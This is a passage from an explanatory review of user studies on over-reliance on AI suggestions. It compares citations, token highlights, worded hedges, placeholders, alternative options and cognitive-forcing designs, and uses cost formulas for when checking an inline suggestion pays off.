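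The participants also wanted sources, but some had followed links to websites that did not exist, and one admitted skipping the check when rushed. They preferred short excerpts showing which part of a page the answer relied on, displayed in a panel that opened within the conversation.

The researchers then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Almost 95% said they verified answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. They most often searched online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their habits, whereas Kim and colleagues recorded clicks and found that 189 of their 308 participants never opened a source.

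In the final experiment, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It came with source icons alone, one of several confidence displays, source icons plus a worded hedge or assurance, or nothing extra. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

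The displays had small effects. People initially trusted answers with source icons or simple confidence labels slightly more than answers with percentages, but often no more than plain answers. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63. They rated answers labeled high confidence 3.77 and those labeled low confidence 3.62. A high-confidence label, compared with a low-confidence one, therefore raised perceived accuracy as much as correctness did, even though the researchers had assigned the labels without regard to correctness.

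Once participants knew whether the answer was correct, the type of display no longer affected their trust. This is limited evidence against such displays, because people who already know whether an answer is correct don't need a display to help them judge it. The experiment also could not show whether a good display helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, since both carried the same icons and labels. Participants saw screenshots, so they could not open the sources. Warren and colleagues measured judgments and gave participants nothing to accept or reject, so the results do not give an over-acceptance rate.

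### The cost of opening a link

Citations can do harm if people take them as proof without opening them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had picked them at random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though doubtful people may have been more likely to check. Kim's participants were also more confident in their final answers when Theta gave sources, including when Theta was wrong.

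Opening the sources was of limited help. When Theta was wrong, Kim's participants reached the right answer 37% of the time if they had clicked a source and 24% of the time if they had not. These groups were self-selected too, so the links may not explain the whole gap.

People who ignore links may be making a sensible choice. Checking a suggestion that one is about to accept saves time on average if:

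$$t < e\,s\,L$$

Here $t$ is the time the check takes, $e$ is the chance that the suggestion is wrong, $s$ is the chance that the source reveals the error, and $L$ is the time lost to an accepted error. In the earlier example of 1,000 suggestions, 11% of the accepted ones were wrong. If a source reveals 80% of errors and an accepted error in ordinary code wastes a minute, a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 5 seconds. Opening a page and finding the right sentence could easily take 30 seconds. For code that handles passwords, where an error wastes 10 minutes, the limit rises to 53 seconds, and opening the page makes sense. For routine email, where an error wastes 5 seconds, the limit is under half a second.

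This is the best argument for putting a short excerpt beside the claim. If the excerpt takes 3 seconds to read, checking becomes worthwhile for ordinary code, but still not for routine email. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), as a sign that people use evidence more when they can open it on the same screen.

The software should copy the excerpt from the page, because a model that writes the excerpt could invent it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) selected passages with BM25, a standard search formula that ranks text by the words it shares with a query and needs no language model. A user who reads the excerpt may notice that even the top-ranked passage has nothing to do with the claim. An excerpt helps less when the page itself is wrong, and it can mislead if it leaves out a following sentence that limits the claim, for example to adults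 or to an older version of a program.

### What could fit in an inline suggestion

An inline suggestion has room for a source label of a few words beside the grey text. Email is the easiest case, because the source is often an earlier message in the same conversation. A suggested due date could carry the label "from Anna's email", and pointing at the label could show the sentence that mentions Friday. If the date doesn't appear in the conversation, the label could read "not in this thread". The software would need to search only a few messages, and the user probably knows how far to trust Anna.

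For code, the most useful label may be "new package", shown when a suggestion includes a package the project doesn't already use. An editor can check this almost instantly and offline. Established projects rarely add packages, so users would see the label rarely enough to notice it. It would also appear even if an attacker had registered the package's name. The editor could then look up the package's age and warn the user if it is very new. A licence label like Amazon's could appear in the same place before the user presses Tab.

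Both labels would leave most suggestions unmarked, because most inline code doesn't name a package or match a public repository. For example, the editor would have no source to show for a wrong `>=`.

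## Highlighting doubtful words and code

An editor can't cite a source for a wrong `>=`, but it can highlight the operator. A mark in the text shows people where to look, which a confidence score for the whole suggestion cannot do. Researchers have tested such marks on code, search results, translations, medical answers and logic questions. In some experiments the marks helped people catch errors, but in others they made people warier of good advice or more willing to accept bad advice.

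### Two kinds of highlight on the same code

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers at a large American technology company three short Python tasks, each with a Codex solution that contained at least one error. The programmers had up to ten minutes to correct each solution and could run a set of tests as often as they liked. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens with a low generation probability, and one with highlights on tokens with a high edit probability.

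The researchers got the edit probabilities by having other programmers fix the same code beforehand. Six people worked on each solution, and the editor highlighted any token that at least four of them had changed or deleted. For generation probability, they chose a cutoff (about 69%) that highlighted about the same amount of code, 205 characters compared with 203.

A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has fixed yet. The edit highlights in the experiment are therefore close to ideal, and the results show what good highlights could achieve rather than what developers can build today.

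The two methods highlighted different parts of the code. In one solution, Codex used syntax from outside Python and gave the function the wrong name. The edit highlights covered these errors, while the generation highlights missed them and marked correct code, such as the `def` that begins a function. Across the three tasks, the generation highlights tended to mark comparison operators, new variable names and the first words of loops and classes, where the model had several reasonable ways to continue.

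| | No highlights | Low generation probability | High edit probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Reached the ten-minute limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added to the code | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Rating of the highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

Programmers were about a minute faster with edit highlights than with generation highlights, a statistically significant difference. They were also 40 seconds faster with edit highlights than with no highlights, but that difference just missed significance (p = 0.066). The time limit probably hides part of the benefit, since so many people ran out of time.

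The differences in tests passed were not significant (p = 0.145), and they mostly reflect who finished in time. On two of the three tasks, everyone who submitted early passed every test. On the third, early finishers without highlights also passed every test, but those with generation highlights passed 33% of the tests and those with edit highlights passed 50%. At most 11 people in each group did that task, so this is only weak evidence that highlights can encourage people to stop too soon.

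Of the tokens that the edit method picked out, 53.5% stayed in the code when the editor did not highlight them and 35.3% when it did. For tokens with low generation probability, the figures were 76.8% and 73.9%, so programmers evidently did not respond to colour alone. One said of the generation highlights, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

Vasconcelos and colleagues also report that programmers kept a larger share of the unhighlighted code when they saw edit highlights (87.1%) than of the whole solution when they saw no highlights (79.3%), but the second figure includes the faulty tokens. The published averages imply that edit highlights covered about 23% of tokens, and that programmers who saw no highlights also kept about 87% of the other tokens. The highlights therefore seem to have directed more edits to the doubtful code without reducing edits elsewhere.

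These results don't measure how often people over-accept inline suggestions. The programmers knew they had to make the code work, whereas someone writing in an editor can press Tab and move on. Every solution contained an error, so the experiment also could not show whether highlights would lead people to reject or break correct code.

### A highlighted fix beside a missing case

One of the three tasks shows that an error can remain even when it is highlighted accurately. The function had to convert a number to base 7, but Codex's version added an unwanted "0" to every result. The edit method highlighted only that "0", and deleting it was enough to pass all the tests.

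The code also lacked a special case that the function needed, and the tests did not check for it. Three of the nine programmers with edit highlights submitted the function without that case, as did three of the 10 with generation highlights and two of the 11 with none. On average, they submitted these incomplete answers after 6.84 minutes with edit highlights, 9.05 minutes with generation highlights and 7.53 minutes with none.

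The groups are too small to show that the highlight made more people miss the case. It may only have led them to the same mistake sooner. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people may rely too much on the highlights themselves, and several participants said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct.

Highlighting can't mark absent code, so Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest putting a sign in the margin where something may be missing. An edit model might not identify the right place, though. Its probabilities come from the edits of programmers who also had tests, and anyone who stopped when the tests passed left no record of the missing case.

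### When marks helped people catch errors

Highlights based on generation probability did work in an experiment on search. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to choose the better of two cars for a delivery business, judged by cargo space relative to length. Participants looked up the measurements with a search tool using GPT-3. The tool was mostly right for the first two pairs of cars. For the third, its first answer usually gave the better car's cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down, which made that car look like the worse choice.

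The tool showed its numbers in plain text to one group. For a second group, it coloured numbers red if their generation probability was 50% or less and green if it was higher. For a third group, it used only the red colouring.

| Colours shown | Chose the right car when the tool's first answer was misleading |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red and green | 58% |
| Red only | 53% |

All three groups did about equally well on the first two pairs, so the colours helped people catch errors without noticeably hurting their performance when the tool was right. People did not rate the tool as significantly less reliable either.

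A car's cargo space with the seats down has one correct value, so generation probability is a better guide to correctness here than for variable names. The researchers also picked a question that the tool tended to get wrong with low confidence. The red marks were therefore unusually accurate, much like the edit highlights in the programming experiment.

Participants could also check an answer easily by asking again. The researchers had supplied the tool with correct measurements for every query except the first one about the third pair, so a second query returned the right figure. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with colours asked a meaningful follow-up question about that pair, compared with only two of 19 without them. People with colours had followed up less often on the previous pair, where the answer was right (five of 24).

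A real tool might repeat its mistake when asked again. In an earlier experiment by the same team, the software always gave the same response to the same query, according to the published version, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025). Repeating a query word for word would therefore have seemed to confirm an error.

Professional translators also corrected more serious errors when they had marks, though the other results are less encouraging. For *QE4PE* (2025), Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues had 24 translators edit machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. In each language, three translators worked without marks, and a different group of three worked with each of three kinds of mark. The first kind showed where at least two of three earlier translators had changed the text, much like the edit highlights for code. The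 second showed where the translation model was uncertain, and the third came from a separate model trained on human-labelled errors.

The researchers planted 13 critical errors. They removed a "not", for example, swapped numbers and replaced the name of one enzyme with another.

| Source of the marks | Planted errors marked | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | – | 44% |
| Earlier translators' changes | 65% | 63% |
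| Translation model's uncertainty | 100% | 60% |
| Model trained on labelled errors | 62% | 60% |

The share of planted errors that translators left in place, a kind of over-acceptance rate, fell from 56% to around 40%. Marks based on the translation model's uncertainty covered all 13 errors in both languages, but translators still left 40% of them. Where the researchers had removed the "not", two of the six translators with these marks restored it, compared with three of the six without marks.

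The marks affected the two languages differently. Italian translators who saw the human-based marks changed 37% of the marked characters, while those without marks changed 18% of the same characters. For Dutch the figures were 26% and 28%, so the marks hardly affected how much of that text people edited. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may play a part, but with three translators in each group, personal habits could explain much of the difference.

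Reviewers then counted the major errors that remained in a sample of the edited texts. The table gives the average for each translator.

| Source of the marks | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 19 | 24 |
| Earlier translators' changes | 6 | 32 |
| Translation model's uncertainty | 42 | 18 |
| Model trained on labelled errors | 28 | 30 |

The highlights that performed best in one language performed worst in the other. The results on planted errors are stronger evidence that highlights can help with obvious errors than that they improve a translation overall.

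No kind of mark made translators consistently faster. Most said the marks had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and one called the marks "more of an eye distraction", but the groups with marks corrected more of the planted errors. A developer who asked only for users' opinions could therefore remove a mark that was helping them catch serious mistakes.

### When marks changed caution instead

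Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared highlights with two other ways of discouraging over-reliance. Each of the 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers varied whether the advice was good or bad.

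One group received plain advice. A second saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer reminding them to verify it and adapt it to their problem. A third saw advice with low-probability words highlighted in red or pink, based on the probability of each word during generation. A fourth received advice without the conclusion, so they had to work out which option the argument supported or do the last calculation step themselves.

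The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. For the jars, good advice means a number closer to the truth than the person's estimate, and following it means moving more than halfway towards it. The d′ columns are calculated from the published rates.

| | Logic: followed good advice | Logic: followed bad advice | Logic: d′ | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice | Jars: d′ |
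|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | 80% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | 74% | 53% | 0.57 |
| Highlights | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 80% | 58% | 0.64 |
| Conclusion left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 45% | 45% | 0.00 |

On the logic questions, highlights worked much like the imaginary Mark X. People followed both bad and good advice less often, though only the drop for bad advice was statistically significant, and d′ barely changed. On the jars, highlights made almost no difference by this measure, but they reduced how often people completely adopted a good estimate, from 47% of cases to 30%.

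Highlights also had side effects. On the logic questions, people who saw them gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. They were also the only group to rate the advice lower than the plain-advice group did on all three measures: accuracy, helpfulness and how confident it made them.

The disclaimer's success on the logic questions is surprising because it was the same every time, like the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment and the pop-up in Röttger's, neither of which helped. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). But this could easily be a chance result, because it was the only significant improvement among 12 comparisons, counting three definitions of following advice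 about the jars, and it did not recur on the jars under any of them. Each person also saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it with longer use.

Leaving out the conclusion had the strongest effect on the jars, where people became equally likely to follow good and bad advice. Some probably decided the last calculation wasn't worth the effort. None of the three interventions significantly changed how often people answered the logic questions correctly.

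A mark can also make people less cautious. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 Americans without medical jobs eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Each came with an answer from GPT-4o mini, and half the answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

One group saw no uncertainty marks. A second group saw each word shaded in red, darker the less likely the model was to generate it. A third group saw the answer as a diagram, with a main claim, the arguments for and against it, and a stated uncertainty for each. The last group saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer.

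| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Clicked a link | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 65.7% | 55.7% | 34.2% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 31.8% | 24.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | No significant change | No significant change |

Word-level marks raised agreement with right answers from 82.7% to 88.6%, and agreement with wrong ones from 51.7% to 57.3%. People accepted more answers of both kinds, which is the opposite of what happened with Mark X. These rates give a d′ (a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) of about 0.9 without marks and 1.0 with them. That difference is well within sampling error, and a second set of estimates in the same paper gives about 1.0 for both.

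Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks offer "local reassurance". The software shaded words red based on how unpredictable they were, not how likely they were to be false. Most words in a fluent answer are highly predictable, so even a wrong answer may contain only a little red. Some participants used the red to decide what to check, while others called it visual noise.

The marks on reasoning steps reduced checking, and participants who saw them reported relying more on the AI. The researchers see a risk that people will study the display instead of checking outside sources. However, this group searched the web for 33.9% of the wrong answers and only 15.7% of the right ones, while the group without marks showed no significant difference, so the searches people dropped may have been mostly unnecessary. Their final answers were about as accurate as before, so the experiment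 shows no clear harm from the reduced checking and no benefit beyond the effort saved.

The diagram may have mattered more than the uncertainty figures in it. It laid out the arguments more clearly than a paragraph, so participants might have searched less even without the figures. The kinds of mark differed in layout and partly in how uncertainty was estimated, so the experiment can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the level of detail.

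### Mark quality and the cost of checking

Much of the conflict between these experiments comes from differences in how often the marks fell on errors and in what people could do about a mark. The earlier example of 1,000 suggestions shows how these two factors combine. Without a mark, users accept 480 of the 800 correct suggestions and 60 of the 200 wrong ones.

Suppose users would otherwise accept 60 wrong suggestions and 480 right ones. A precise mark that appears on 70% of wrong suggestions and 10% of right ones would flag 42 wrong and 48 right. An uninformative mark that appears on 30% of both would flag 18 wrong and 144 right.

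Users might reject half of the marked suggestions without checking them, or they might check each one, catch every marked error and keep every correct suggestion.

| | No mark | Precise mark | Uninformative mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks needed for each error caught | – | 2 | 9 |
| d′ if users reject half of the marked suggestions unchecked | 0.78 | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| d′ if users check every marked suggestion | 0.78 | 1.59 | 1.06 |

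Even the uninformative mark helps people who check marked suggestions, but only as random spot checks would. They have to make nine checks for every error they find, and few people would keep that up. If people reject marked suggestions without checking, the uninformative mark makes them slightly worse at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

A more precise mark also justifies a longer check. In the earlier calculation for ordinary code, 11% of accepted suggestions were wrong, so checking saved time only if it took less than about 5 seconds. With the precise mark, 47% of the marked suggestions are wrong, so the limit rises to about 22 seconds. With the uninformative mark, it stays at about 5 seconds.

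The programmers who saw edit highlights and the car buyers who saw red numbers had something like the precise mark, and both could check quickly by running a test or asking again. Bo's participants saw highlights based on generation probability, and the researchers had asked them not to consult other sources, so they could only rethink the problem or trust the advice less. The results for the logic questions suggest that they trusted it less.

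Other research on language models supports the point about quality. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that token-level uncertainty does not always match whether the output is correct, particularly when the prompt contains examples or other context. Marks based on agreement among samples would still miss errors that the model repeats in every sample. *SpanUQ* (2026) also warns that readers may assume someone has checked the unmarked text.

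Developers do not yet have highlights for ordinary code that are as good as the edit highlights. Gros and Devanbu's best predictions for real GitHub projects were useful, but far less informative than a record of what six programmers had already changed.

### Task and expertise

Better marks do not always produce better results. In translation, marks based on earlier translators' changes did little better on planted errors than automatic marks. Professional editors already compare every sentence with the original, so marks can save them little searching. Some said that missed errors had led them to disregard the marks and check each sentence themselves. Checking every sentence would also protect them from trusting unmarked text too much.

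Less experienced programmers have more to gain from seeing where an error is, but may not know how to fix it. In Vasconcelos's experiment, programmers with under a year of Python experience passed 8.3% of the tests, compared with 51.5% for those with more than five years. This gap is larger than the effect of any highlight. The less experienced programmers also tended to struggle more with the highlights. One participant did not know "if I need to delete it or add something to it".

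In Villavicencio's experiment, even participants who were willing to check the answers often lacked the knowledge to use what they found. One reported verifying the answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right, the score expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. Marking a doubtful medical claim would probably help a doctor, who can judge the evidence, more than it would help a patient.

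Marks also work better for some errors than others. They suit a wrong number, a missing "not" that makes a sentence look suspicious, or a misspelled function name, because the user can correct something close to the mark. They suit a flawed argument less well, because each word in it may be fine. In the logic questions, GPT-4o could express a bad inference in ordinary language, and shading an unusual word would not show where the reasoning failed.

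In an inline tool, highlighting is therefore most promising for short items that have one right value and can be checked quickly. An email program could shade an uncertain due date and let the user open the message that mentions it. A code editor could shade a doubtful `>=` and offer to run the function with a value exactly on the boundary. In the digit-rotation example, the programmer would then see the wrong result without working out what the shading meant.

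## Worded doubt, alternatives and added effort

A highlight is quick to read, but it leaves the user to work out what is wrong. A tool can also express uncertainty in words, offer alternative suggestions, or require some action before the user can accept a suggestion. Each of these takes the user more time, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough errors, or serious enough ones.

### Hedges in complete answers

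In an experiment that preceded the one on sources and explanations, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024, *I'm Not Sure, But*) asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. For two of these groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

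People answered 64% of the questions correctly when the AI never hedged, 68% when it used impersonal hedges and 73% when it used first-person ones. Only the first-person group did significantly better than the group without hedges, but the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, so the experiment doesn't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "It's not clear". People without AI did about as well as the first-person group, at 74%, and took less time.

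The table separates hedged and unhedged answers. The d′ values are calculated from the published estimates.

| Answers people saw | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that never hedged | 89% | 67% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, no hedge on this answer | 92% | 56% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedge on this answer | 89% | 48% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge on this answer | 95% | 67% | 1.18 |
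| Impersonal group, hedge on this answer | 83% | 52% | 0.91 |

Within each group, a hedge made people more cautious about that answer but no better at judging it, because the hedges were random. But people who sometimes saw hedges judged even the unhedged answers better than people who never saw any. Hedges may have reminded them to check, since 13 participants wrote that the AI's expressions of doubt had prompted them to search for themselves. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the estimates come from separate statistical models, so the comparison between groups is only suggestive.

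First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again. People rated their willingness 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges, 3.25 with no hedges and 3.36 with impersonal hedges.

### What readers take from the wording

A hedge can be more useful if it reflects what the model can estimate about its own errors. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that information ordinary answers convey in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 122 people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with about 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows bell curves of equal spread, those AUCs correspond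 to a d′ of about 1 for the models and a third for the readers.

Another 179 people rated answers that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", with the opening chosen regardless of the model's confidence. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match that confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Nobody used a system whose hedges consistently matched its confidence, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to rely more on such hedges.

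The matched hedges did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions correctly. Participants knew little about the subjects, and when they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A hedge can lead people to doubt an answer without helping them find a better one. Programmers can check a suggestion more easily because they can run the code.

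Longer explanations also made people more confident without helping them judge the answers. A hedge at the start of a long drafted reply may therefore lose some of its effect by the end.

The exact wording also affects how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), the rate was 4% for answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% for "I'm completely sure it's". All the rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 ratings per phrase, so the gap between "pretty" and "fairly" could be due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 52% is too large for that. A tool that wrote "I'm not sure" beside every suggestion with a 70% chance of being right would probably lead people to reject many good ones.

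How much people rely on a confident or hedged answer can also depend on the language. Rathi and colleagues gave hard geography questions to 45 English-French, 45 English-German and 45 English-Japanese bilinguals. Participants saw only the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They also relied on hedged openings more in Japanese than in English.

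Rathi and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying the reliance rate by the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong. For GPT-4o, the risk is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese, so hedges need to be tested again after translation. Japanese users don't necessarily accept more wrong answers overall, because these figures cover only strongly worded answers, which GPT-4o seldom gave in Japanese.

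Hedges also depend on the model's confidence being reasonably accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A tool that based its hedges on these estimates would hedge too little on hard tasks, where errors are most likely, and too much on the easiest ones, where errors are rare.

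### Leaving a blank

A hedge inside an inline suggestion becomes part of the user's text, so the editor has to show it separately. It could put a note such as "check the boundary" beside a line of code, but there is hardly any room for a note when the suggestion is half a sentence.

A placeholder avoids this by leaving out only the doubtful part. The email program could suggest "The invoice is due on [date]", and pressing Tab would accept the rest and move the cursor to the blank. In the digit-rotation code, the editor could offer `>` and `>=` with neither selected. The user then has to supply the doubtful part and can't accept it by habit.

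Whether a blank is better than a guess depends on how long it takes to fill. Suppose people accept every right guess and a share $F$ of wrong ones, and replace the wrong guesses they notice. A blank saves time on average if:

$$f < (1-g)\,[FL + (1-F)f]$$

Here $f$ is the time to fill the blank, $g$ is the chance that the guess is right, and $L$ is the time lost to an accepted error. If filling the blank takes 3 seconds and $F$ is 30%, the tool should leave a blank in ordinary code when its guess is less than about 85% likely to be right. With the earlier figures, the threshold is 98% for code that handles passwords and 17% for routine email. A wrong due date can easily waste more than the 5 seconds assumed for email, so dates should have a higher threshold than greetings.

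An unfilled blank should also be impossible to miss. In code, the editor can insert a symbol that stops the program from running. An email program would have to block any message that still contained "[date]".

In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as renting an apartment. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. They accepted 52% of faulty responses unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They also accepted more correct responses, 76% compared with 61%. Answering questions therefore mostly made people less cautious, and hardly changed how well they told correct responses from faulty ones (d′ was about 0.66, compared with 0.56).

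They were also more likely to accept errors related to what the assistant had asked about. In one scenario, the assistant asked whether they wanted to install a smart lock themselves, then suggested a lock that matched their preference but would arrive after the deadline. People accepted 60% of responses with such errors and 43% of those with errors elsewhere. Filling in a date is a smaller task than answering questions about preferences, but it could similarly make people feel they have already dealt with the surrounding sentence. A test of placeholders should therefore include errors next to the blank.

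### Choosing between alternatives

A placeholder works when the user knows what belongs in it. A programmer who has never heard of a safer function can't type its name but might recognise it in a list. *HILDE* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a code assistant built on this idea.

HiLDe records the alternative tokens at each step of generation and uses the model to preview the rest of the line for each one. A second, faster model explains how each preview differs from the original, labels the difference significant, minor or incorrect, and scores its importance. HiLDe combines these scores with the first model's uncertainty, so it highlights a choice between two ways of storing a password but not a choice between two variable names. This addresses the main weakness of highlights based on generation probability, which often mark harmless choices.

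Clicking a highlight shows the alternatives with their explanations. When the user picks one, the model rewrites everything after it. The new code could differ unnecessarily from the original, so HiLDe generates ten versions and keeps the closest one.

The researchers tested HiLDe on 18 people, nearly all students, who knew Python well but knew little about security. Each did two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model and offered up to five complete alternatives. Nobody told them to focus on security.

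| Average | Ordinary assistant | HiLDe |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws | 3.89 | 2.67 |
| Time before accepting a suggestion | 36 seconds | 76 seconds |
| Time per task | 6.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Trust in AI-written code, out of 5 | 3.72 | 3.39 |

The reduction in flaws was statistically significant, but the increase in task time narrowly was not (p = 0.053). If the flaw counts cover each person's two tasks, HiLDe added a little over three minutes for each flaw avoided. That extra time is worthwhile when it prevents a flaw such as an insecurely stored password, which could take far longer to fix later.

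In the password task, every solution written with the ordinary assistant stored passwords insecurely. The assistant's alternatives mostly repeated the same method, and some participants took the repetition as a sign of quality. One called a repeated pattern "the only true way to do this". HiLDe let people see less likely options and read why they were safer.

HiLDe could help only when its list included a good option. In one task, none of its users chose the function that would have fixed a particular security vulnerability. One participant using the ordinary assistant fixed it after reading the documentation. A list of alternatives may discourage people from looking elsewhere.

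The comparison favours HiLDe in some ways. The researchers chose tasks where the model was likely to write insecure code, and adjusted HiLDe's instructions to bring up security. Users sometimes read directly in the explanations that one option was safer, so the effect of seeing alternatives can't be separated from the effect of reading a security warning. The researchers also didn't measure how often people replaced good code with something worse.

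Some participants found the extra choices tiring. One said the choices ended up "hindering my own thought process", and another found HiLDe cumbersome for simple code. Picking an alternative could also undo choices made further down in the code, and some people left the code as it was rather than redo those choices.

### Making people stop first

Cognitive forcing goes further by changing the procedure so that people have to think before they accept. Hospitals use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement.

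In one version, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they decided first and could then revise their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Some of them also saw a confidence percentage when the AI was unsure. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient.

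| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the system complex, out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced over-acceptance by a quarter but brought almost no overall gain. The averages imply that people also followed fewer right suggestions, about 67% compared with 72% without forcing. Since three-quarters of the suggestions were right, this small drop cancelled most of the benefit. These rates give a d′ of about 0.5 with forcing and 0.2 without it, so people became somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, as well as more cautious.

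*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the most effective designs as often frustrating or cumbersome. The dislike was fairly mild in Buçinca's experiment, where people found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but their trust and willingness to use the system did not drop significantly. People may even welcome forcing when it suits the way they work. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) cites a tool for reviewing usability tests that withheld the AI's suggestions until reviewers had studied the video themselves. The reviewers saw the tool as more efficient and trusted its suggestions more, because they wanted to use their own expertise first.

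The benefit does not always carry over to other tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing did not reduce AI's influence on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. People who dislike effortful thinking were especially unlikely to benefit. In Buçinca's experiment, such people improved almost as much as others at picking the ingredient, but did not improve significantly at the whole task.

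An editor can check code more directly by requiring a test before it accepts a suggestion. According to *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants* (2026), checking a Copilot suggestion usually means applying it, running the tests and undoing it if they fail. An editor that ran the tests on a temporary copy would save some of that work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests asking reviewers to name the failure they expect before they see the test result, which makes them think about what could go wrong. Tests still miss problems they don't cover, such as those in the insecure code that the participant in Perry's experiment submitted once it passed.

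### When friction is worth it

People use inline suggestions because pressing Tab is quick, which is the obvious objection to adding effort. *Understanding User Mental Models in AI-Driven Code Completion Tools* (Desolda, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the 56 developers in its workshops wanted minimal suggestions, with further details only on request. A confirmation box after every Tab would go against that preference, and people would soon dismiss it as automatically as they press Tab.

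The time that extra steps take supports the objection for most suggestions. The earlier limit on how long a source check can take applies to any extra step before acceptance. If the step prevents a quarter of accepted errors, as in Buçinca's experiment, it can take up to 1.7 seconds in ordinary code and 17 seconds in code that handles passwords. In routine email, the limit is about a seventh of a second. A 30-second wait would be worthwhile only if an accepted error wasted at least 18 minutes. The real limits are lower, because these figures ignore the correct suggestions that people lose.

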